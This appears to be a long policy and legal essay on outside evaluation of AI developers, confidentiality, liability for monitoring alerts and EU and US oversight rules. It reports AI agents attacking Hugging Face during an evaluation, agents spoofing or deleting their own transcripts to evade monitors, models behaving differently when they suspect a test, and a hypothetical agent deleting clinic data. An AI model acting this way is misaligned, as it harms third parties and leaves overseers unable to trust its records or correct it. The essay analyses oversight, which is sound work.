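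These arrangements don't amount to employee-level access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has access to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

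OpenAI has therefore not yet kept Altman's promise as he worded it, but the pilots go well beyond earlier practice. When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, publicly known voluntary audits involved black-box access and limited background documents. Two years later, outsiders can read raw reasoning and query unreleased models. A more serious gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

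A dispute over Apollo's access became public in early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access planned for the first stage. Chen said evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

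The scope matters because one of the four claims Apollo is supposed to establish is that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers. A single example could disprove this, but evidence from part of one training run can't show that it holds for the rest. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be a fair reading of partial evidence, but it wouldn't amount to a pass.

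### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had worked closely with METR's Hugging Face investigation. Understanding AI reports what each researcher says the company told them.

Tomek Korbak, whose job included coordinating with METR, says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets. He denies sharing any. Jasmine Wang, whose account doesn't involve evaluators, says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

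OpenAI says all three researchers mishandled sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust", and that their raising safety concerns played no part in its decision. The researchers attribute the decision to their campaign to keep models' reasoning monitorable. They also deny telling The Information about Astra's design.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is talking to outsiders can still break a disclosure rule, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against critics. To choose between the accounts, an independent reviewer would need to see what information the researchers shared, which rule covered it and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same.

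The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less, and evaluators depend on employees to learn which records exist and which questions to ask. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss would reduce this effect if they let staff say enough to be useful.

### Does confidentiality protect secrets or limit scrutiny?

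Some restrictions are easy to justify, such as Anthropic keeping customer data from METR, which can judge most risks without it. The harder cases involve information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that such information had been a recurring source of disputes. Rivals would like to know the architecture of Anthropic's models, for example, but a model's architecture can also affect how much reasoning it writes down. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture has to take the developer's word for it, as outsiders do with OpenAI's statement about the depth of Astra.

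Other rules restrict more than technical secrets. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, even a failure rate that would be of little help to competitors. The rule may stop competitors from learning what OpenAI is developing, but it also covers the kind of model that carried out the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI hold back information that only its employees have. Apollo can partly offset this by saying when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold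 data merely because it is unfavourable.

Evaluators may also restrain themselves. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement, including which redactions it contested. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of a risk report. An absence of complaints about redactions therefore doesn't establish that the redactions were fair. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the same imbalance of power between evaluators and companies across the field.

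A reviewer who could read both the full and the published versions of reports could test whether a company redacts passages to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment. Suppose it removes 30 of 100 unfavourable passages and 10 of 100 favourable ones. The unfavourable passages may contain more technical detail, so the reviewer should compare passages with similar amounts of it. If the gap remains, the company is probably suppressing criticism. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could make this comparison, though a reviewer with no connection to OpenAI would be more convincing.

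Records of refused requests would also help, particularly if they included how many employees could already see the material. Withholding material that only five engineers can open is easier to defend than withholding material that hundreds can read. If OpenAI's own researchers really had no access to the main model from the July attack, the company's refusal to let METR query it looks more like a security measure than an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

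Developers could also set a date for each redaction to expire. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, and publishing the passage then would do little harm. If the old redactions turned out to cover mostly technical details, evaluators would have reason to trust new ones. If they covered mostly failures, regulators would have good grounds to take decisions about redaction away from the developer.

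## Does seeing more make a developer more liable?

Developers also have reason to be careful about what they record and whom they show it to because someone may use it against them in court. A claimant would find it very useful to have a log showing that a company's monitor flagged a danger and nobody acted. But a developer that doesn't monitor its model can still be liable, because in many lawsuits the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the danger.

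Much of this law is unsettled, and for now lawyers are mostly applying older rules to new facts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) called responsibility for an AI's own actions an untested legal question. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers, and Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) argues for changing the law.

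### When knowledge matters

The importance of an internal alert depends on the type of claim:

| Type of case | What the other side must show | What an ignored alert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm | Evidence that it could foresee the harm |
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous | Little about knowledge, but perhaps evidence of the defect |
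| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew of or could have known of | Evidence that the danger was known or knowable |
| Crime of recklessness | Someone consciously ignored a serious risk | Evidence of awareness, if a person read the alert |
| Crime of knowledge | Someone was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal | The same, but a vague alert may fall short |

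In negligence, a common guide is a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it shows why an alert matters: a reasonable company that received one would raise its estimate of P.

Public statements can also make a harm foreseeable. Hawthorne (2026) notes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of AI companies have publicly said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that hurt third parties. A company whose chief executive has said this will struggle to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable, whatever its logs contain.

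According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, most ordinary criminal statutes require a defendant to have acted knowingly, but prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts. Under a two-part test the US Supreme Court set out in 2011, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Never having built a monitor would probably not meet this test alone, but a developer might meet it if its staff suspected a serious fault and switched off the monitor to avoid confirming it.

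Past cases suggest that warnings matter a lot but don't guarantee a conviction. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and there had been about 30 earlier incidents. Indiana prosecutors accused Ford of reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew about the design flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. Prosecutors dropped charges against FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal pharmacies, although they alleged that the company had received several official warnings. According to Just Security, a person who helps someone else commit a crime is generally guilty only if they intended to help, so knowledge alone is rarely enough.

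Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law focuses on senior managers. Both require a person with a guilty mind. An alert that only another program has processed may therefore prove little in a criminal case, though in a negligence case the main complaint could be that no person read it.

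### One alert, from log to courtroom

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. On 2 March, the developer's activation probe scores one of the agent's actions 0.93 for deleting data without permission, just above the alert threshold of 0.9. The chain of thought contains the words "nobody will miss these". A reviewer spends four minutes on the alert and closes it as a false alarm. On 23 March, the agent deletes a list of follow-up appointments, and a patient who misses her treatment becomes seriously ill. She sues the developer in an American federal court.

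The log contains the score, the threshold, the text, the model version and the reviewer's note. It probably doesn't contain the activations, because a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B produces about 1.3 megabytes of them per token, or 6.5 gigabytes for a 5,000-token task. An expert could recompute them, but only if the developer had kept the exact text and that version of the model.

A company has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Suppose this developer deletes its logs after 30 days, so the alert would disappear on 1 April. If the clinic complains on 25 March and threatens to sue, the developer has to stop the deletion. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the record can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the patient's case. Under the federal rules, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost record was unfavourable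 to the developer only if the developer meant to deprive the patient of it. If the developer had no reason to expect a lawsuit until 10 April, it would usually face no penalty, because its routine deletion came first. Short retention periods can therefore protect a developer, unless another rule requires it to keep the logs longer.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. The patient's lawyers ask for the alert, similar alerts about the same model, and messages about how staff chose the threshold. The developer can object that a request is irrelevant or out of proportion to the case. That might defeat a demand for every trace the model ever produced, but probably not one for a few hundred similar alerts. Trade secrecy rarely justifies withholding the material entirely, since the judge can restrict access to lawyers and experts. The developer also cannot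 shield the alert by copying a lawyer into an email about it, because legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, not the underlying facts.

When the two sides argue over what the company knew, the developer's best defence is that a noisy signal is not knowledge. If 99 of every 100 alerts are false, a reviewer who sees one has good reason to doubt it. This defence is strong against a charge that requires knowledge, but weaker in negligence. Suppose a proper investigation would have cost $200 and the patient's injury amounts to $1 million. Even a 1% chance of that injury is an expected loss of $10,000, so the developer should have investigated. If only one real alert in a hundred would have led to such an injury, the expected loss falls to $100, which is less than the cost of investigating, and the decision to stop after four minutes looks reasonable.

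This defence is risky because the developer has to disclose its false-alarm records to prove the 99% figure. Those records may show that alerts with scores above 0.92 were right much more often, or that nobody ever measured how many real problems the probe missed.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, could lead to a similar argument. Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026) reports that the engineers on duty saw that the unusual traffic was connected to the company's tests and a shared software store, but did not stop the runs. A claimant would say this put the company on notice. OpenAI could reply that its engineers saw internal traffic with an ordinary explanation and did not know from it that agents would attack another company. Both could be true, so a negligence claim would probably depend on whether the engineers should have investigated further.

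American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect. This rule encourages companies to repair faults, and it should cover OpenAI's decision to expand its monitoring after the attack. The company's public statements are less clearly protected. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A claimant could cite that claim as evidence that a workable precaution existed.

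### Lawsuits that cite a company's own flags

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and that OpenAI's own systems had tracked his decline. They say the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A court would have to test these allegations.

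The flags came from software that scored messages and images, not from the model's activations. Still, a probe's score would raise the same legal question of whether a company knows what its automated systems have recorded.

The Raines cite an OpenAI claim that the software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If that rate applied to every kind of message, and one message in 10,000 contained such content, the software would raise about 20 false flags for each true one. OpenAI could therefore argue that a single flag means little, but it would have a much harder time dismissing hundreds from one account. The Raines also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20, but they say their son's use of ChatGPT rose about as steeply over a similar period, which makes the increase weaker evidence. To decide what OpenAI knew, a court would want to know whether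 any employee saw the scores and what the software was supposed to do when they were high.

Claimants can also argue that a company could have prevented harm but didn't. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The family of Bowen Wan, who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan to come off her epilepsy medication, makes a similar argument from OpenAI's published rules for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes their claim that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the family accuses OpenAI of failing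 to intervene although it could flag dangerous conversations. None of these arguments depends on the company having received an internal alert. If courts accept them, a developer that chose not to use its monitoring tools may be almost as liable as one that ignored a warning from them.

The 2026 rulings covered here are mostly procedural. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the cases base their negligence claims partly on violations of criminal law, including a ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" could make state of mind matter in claims that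 otherwise wouldn't depend on it.

In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause another case, over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man killing his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), his decision concerned the overlap with state proceedings, so it doesn't settle whether an automated flag counts as a company's knowledge. Courts will have many chances to address that question. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in October.

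A company may also have to defend a decision it made after reading the evidence. OpenAI suspended the account of the person who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that OpenAI's Brian Fishman testified that the company had not found credible and imminent planning, its threshold for a referral. Consistently applying a written threshold is evidence of care, but the threshold also gives a claimant something specific to criticise, and the suspension proves that somebody was concerned.

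### Does it pay not to look?

Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, describes the worst incentive: "If one does not know, one does not have to disclose." He speculates that this incentive helps explain why OpenAI chose a model design that may be harder to monitor. He offers no evidence of such a motive, and OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater capability. But the incentive could exist even if it did not influence that decision.

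A simple model shows when it would. Let a₀ be the chance that a developer without monitoring has to pay when its model injures someone, and a₁ the chance for a developer with monitoring, whose records may show that it had notice. If monitoring prevents a share r of injuries, it lowers the developer's expected damages when

(1 − r) × a₁ < a₀

Suppose records raise the chance that the developer pays for an injury from 30% to 60%. If monitoring prevents 60% of injuries, the developer can expect to pay for 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the original number, down from 30%, and it saves money. If monitoring prevents only 40%, that share rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the developer pays more in damages even though its model injures fewer people.

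This suggests that the riskiest choice, legally, is to install a monitor and then give it too few reviewers, because the monitor keeps producing evidence of danger while r stays low. A developer that reviews alerts promptly raises r and perhaps lowers a₁, because it can use the same logs to prove it took care, for example by showing that staff tested the threshold, read nearly every alert within an hour and stopped the runs that worried them.

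A lack of records can also raise a₀. A developer that deployed a powerful agent without monitoring would have to explain to a jury why it omitted a precaution that its rivals used. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies to document their risk controls because jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

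The model leaves out monitoring costs, reputational damage and punitive damages, which can be heavy if a company ignored a known danger. It still shows that lawmakers have two ways to make looking worthwhile. They can protect developers that look, which lowers a₁, or make it more costly not to look or not to disclose, which raises a₀. The European Union has mostly chosen the second.

### The EU's presumptions

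The revised Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Claimants don't have to prove fault. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but several provisions make this easier:

| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. |
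| Article 10(2) | The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. |
| Article 10(4) | The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. |
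| Article 10(5) | The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. |
| Article 11(1)(e) | The defendant can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. |

If the clinic's patient sued under these rules and the developer withheld the alert, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The patient also wouldn't have to explain how the agent worked internally, a task the directive's preamble gives as an example of excessive difficulty.

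Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has at its disposal, so a developer that never ran a probe has no alert to hand over. The patient can still rely on Article 10(4), though, and a developer with no records will find it harder to rebut the presumption. Nor can a developer base the Article 11 defence on its own ignorance, because the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. As tools for reading internal states improve and spread, more defects will count as discoverable, even for developers that don't use them. Member states may restrict this defence, so its reach will vary.

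Only individuals can claim under the directive, for harms such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to private property, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it. Information as such isn't a product under the directive, so it is arguable whether the directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's advice. Products placed on the market before the cut-off remain under the 1985 rules, which have no comparable provisions on disclosure.

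### Can a trace prove what a model intended?

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They begin with the Hugging Face attack, which they call a "conspiracy", and similar incidents involving Anthropic's and Google's models. An earlier article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argued for designing AI agents to obey human laws.

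Their concern has a good legal basis. A conspiracy requires an agreement and an intention to carry it out, and many other offences depend on whether someone acted deliberately or by mistake. If investigators can see only that an agent sent a password to a stranger, they may be unable to tell whether it was stealing the password or made a mistake. They would then struggle to decide whether the developer had trained an agent to deceive or had given a careless one too much access.

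A readable trace may still be poor evidence of a model's intent, partly because the record may not be genuine. Henry quotes METR's finding that the agents in the July attack researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts", and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been "successfully spoofed in some places". The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

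A genuine trace may still give the wrong reasons for an action, because models sometimes write false justifications and NLA text can contain confabulations. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. An expert would need to rerun the model with a stated reason removed to find out whether that reason affected what the model did. METR could not do this for the main model in the July attack.

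Courts could reasonably give more weight to incriminating text than to innocent text. A model trained to appear well behaved is unlikely to write "Let's hack" unless hacking is relevant to the task. A clean trace proves much less, since the model may have left out the important part. But incriminating text can also mislead if the model was writing fiction or considering a plan it then rejected.

A trace can also be strong evidence of what a developer could have known, even if it is weak evidence of why the model acted. In the clinic case, the words "nobody will miss these" matter because a reviewer read them three weeks before the patient fell ill. She doesn't have to prove that they were the agent's real reason for deleting anything. In most lawsuits against developers, showing what the developer could have known will probably be a more important use of traces than showing why the model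 acted.

Some scholars would avoid the question of intent. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to treat AI systems much as medieval English law treated dogs, according to how dangerous they are and whether someone is answerable for them. A court can make a dog's owner pay compensation without establishing what the dog intended. Under this approach, O'Keefe and Winter's argument is less decisive for compensation, but readable reasoning would still help to establish whether an AI system's owner ignored a warning and how to prevent a repeat.

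### Protecting people who look

Evaluators face legal risks of their own. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration explains in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that companies may accuse researchers of infringing copyright, breaking a contract or getting around terms of service, for instance by collecting data automatically. A 2021 Supreme Court decision narrowed the main American law against computer misuse, but researchers still have fears. Evaluators who work inside a company also sign confidentiality agreements, so they could be sued for breach of contract if they publish too much. A court can also order evaluators to hand over their notes, which gives developers another reason not to invite them.

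Several people who responded to NTIA proposed a safe harbour, a rule protecting research into AI risks from claims over intellectual property or other liability. The main objection is that a thief could claim to be a researcher. Someone trying to extract hidden reasoning to copy a model may send much the same requests as someone testing whether extraction is possible. NTIA therefore recommends vetting researchers and limiting their access. Lawmakers could also limit the protection to people who register, make only a modest number of requests and report what they find. But if developers controlled the register, they could exclude their critics, so an independent body should keep it.

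A privilege for safety audits would keep their findings out of court, so that developers could investigate faults candidly. In the formula for whether monitoring pays, it lowers a₁, the chance that a developer with monitoring has to pay for an injury. But it could hide the evidence an injured person needs most, especially if a company labelled all its monitoring an audit. American aviation law offers a sensible compromise. Claimants suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. An AI equivalent would protect an auditor's analysis while leaving the alerts, traces and reviewers' notes open to discovery. It would reassure developers less than a full privilege, since an alert can be damaging without any analysis, but claimants could still obtain any evidence that would have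 been available without the audit.

An early version of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would instead have given developers some protection against claims for personal injury and property damage if state-approved private bodies certified their models. Legislators later amended the bill, so these terms are not a guide to California law.

Such protection would give developers a reason to submit to outside checks, but it would also make a favourable judgement very valuable to them. If developers could choose and pay their certifiers, they would tend to favour lenient ones. A certifier may also miss a fault that appears only in use or after further training.

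Complete immunity for certified developers would leave an injured person with no compensation whenever the certifier had made a mistake. A presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care would be a weaker protection, because the claimant could try to rebut it. She would need the developer's alerts and traces to do that, so the presumption would be fair only if the developer had kept them and courts could order their disclosure.

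## What can an oversight regime reasonably require?

Courts usually deal with a model's internal states after the harm has happened, using whatever records the developer kept. Legislators and regulators can act earlier by deciding what developers must record, report and open to inspection. A duty that involves internal states is reasonable if it passes a test of three questions:

- Can developers meet it with the methods they have now?
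- Would it help overseers correct something, for instance by stopping an action, retraining a model or withdrawing it?
- Is the gain worth the delay, the exposure of secrets and private data, and the legal cost?

If a law required developers to give a full causal account of every decision a model makes, they would be unable to comply but would still file something. They could have a model write fluent accounts, some of them false, which might leave overseers worse off than having no account at all.

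The question about costs can be written roughly as

p × c × H > D + E + L

where p is the chance that the duty reveals a fault overseers would otherwise have missed, c is the chance that they can then correct it in time, H is the harm they would avoid, and D, E and L are the costs of delay, exposure and litigation. Nobody can put reliable numbers on all of these, but the formula separates finding a fault from correcting it. A report every six months might have a high p for a gradual change in how models reason. Its c is close to zero for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the breach itself lasted about three days.

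### What the rules demand now

The European Union has the most direct power to look inside a model. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*) allows the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model when the office lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying with the act, or when it is investigating Union-wide risks. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

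The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include the weights, the machines that host the model, everything the developer's own employees can reach, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A running model's "system state" very probably covers activations and chains of thought, though the list doesn't name either. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, if the evaluation's integrity requires it.

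Under Article 92, the Commission can require a developer to open its models only as part of an evaluation by the AI Office. The Commission must give its reasons, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The regulation also requires the Commission, when assessing outside experts' independence, to consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it counts against organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which gained much of their experience of inside access through agreements with developers.

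More routine demands appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. For developers that sign, the Code reaches internal states in three main places:

- During an evaluation, internal teams and independent outsiders should have adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients and chains of thought.
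- After release, an adequate number of independent evaluators should have free access to the chains of thought of the most capable version on the market, and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer's report to the AI Office should cover material changes in the risks. One example in the Code is a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". Another is a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or capability.

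The Code also describes at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so following this guidance would give evaluators much more time.

The phrase "as appropriate" is the weak point. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose, so developers and evaluators can disagree about whether a particular test requires access to activations. Developers can also skip outside evaluation if a new model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator.

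American state laws rely much more on documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports among the common duties in laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Neither state's law gives an outside evaluator a general right to read activations or chains of thought. But SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, and they may struggle to recognise those cases without reading some internal states.

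Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added yearly audits by independent third parties, which begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The act includes rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. How far an audit reaches into internal states will probably depend on the developer's framework. An auditor has a good reason to ask for chain-of-thought logs and the monitor's error rates if the framework relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, but less reason if it relies only on tests of outputs.

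The Illinois law, *SB0315*, is also aimed at disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deleting one patient's appointment, as a clinic's agent might, falls far below that threshold. Only state attorneys general can enforce the three state laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so an injured patient could not sue under them either.

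| Rule | Main demand | Does it reach internal states? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access for a particular evaluation | Yes, if the Commission requests it |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation and reports to the AI Office | Yes, where appropriate, for developers that sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, reports and a yearly audit | Only if the audit calls for it |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, reports and incident notices | Not directly |
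| California SB 53 | Framework, reports and incident notices | Not directly |

### Should approval depend on looking inside?

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see internal states because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. One piece of evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on its o3 model. When the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment, because it involves editing the chain of thought.

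Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. Apollo cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test 6.5% of the time but wrote about the suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have raw chains of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. When there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to its activations by default.

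Apollo also proposes access parity. If a developer's own safety team used some kind of access, outside evaluators would get the equivalent unless the developer could show that the evaluators didn't need it or that an alternative was just as good. This does well on feasibility, since the developer has already shown that the method works on its own machines. But a developer that did little work on its models' internals would have to give outsiders little access, so the rule would be better with a minimum level of access for everyone. Apollo carries out evaluations like these and would benefit from such rules, but the o3 experiment is still a good argument for them.

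Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Open-Box Fallacy* against making evidence from a model's internal states the condition for approving a use. They accept that such evidence is valuable, but consider it unnecessary where someone can independently check the outputs, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to take away a surgeon's licence.

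The paper proposes six conditions for approving a particular use of AI: a defined scope, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a named party responsible, a route for appeals and a procedure for withdrawal. For a deployment d, each condition scores v = 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it isn't. The result is the lowest score:

VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A hospital that understood every step of a model's computation could still score 0 if nobody checked the model's results after installation, a gap that an average would hide.

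This standard is convincing for narrow uses whose outputs people can check. If software looks for tumours in scans, doctors will eventually learn from biopsies how often it was right. But the standard applies to deployment in a particular field, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, before anyone had decided to deploy their main model for any use. The comparison with surgeons also has limits, because a fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a bad surgeon harms only her own patients.

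Some of the paper's evidence supports inspecting a model's internal states as much as it supports caution. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well the activations revealed hazards and how well the model's outputs reflected them. They reasonably take this to show that understanding a model doesn't by itself correct it. But a monitor that read those activations might have caught hazards that the outputs missed, as the experiments with guard models suggest.

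The lowest-score rule could also be very strict in practice. The paper cites a review in which only 62 of 692 documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Taken literally, a rule requiring such a study would have blocked the other 630 devices. Perhaps many of them should have waited, but regulators would need to decide whether a missing study always outweighs the benefit to patients.

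Konrad and colleagues disagree with Apollo less than their title suggests. They accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. Apollo wants evaluators to have that evidence but doesn't claim that it should decide every approval. Regulators could sensibly accept both arguments by requiring access to internals for the most capable general models and approving ordinary uses based mainly on results.

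When lobbying over drafts of the Code, industry representatives argued that reporting on a fixed timetable would take safety staff away from more useful work, and that broad access for evaluators went well beyond existing practice. The final Code partly addresses the complaint about timetables by requiring updates at least every six months only for a signatory's most capable models, with an exception for models whose abilities and behaviour haven't changed. The complaint about access is weaker now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have hosted evaluators, though security is still a good reason to control how evaluators work.

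Another common objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. Tlaie and Farrell agree, but see the shortage as a reason to begin with the most capable models and the riskiest uses, because waiting would let poor practices become the norm. They suggest that national authorities accredit evaluators. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare, which seems a reasonable compromise.

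### Six candidate duties

The test gives quite different results for six duties that legislators might consider.

| Duty | Possible now? | Would it help overseers? | Limit that binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every decision causally | No | Yes, if the explanations were true | Readable reports carry too little of the cause |
| Publish raw chains of thought | Yes | A little | Copying, and pressure to make the text look safe |
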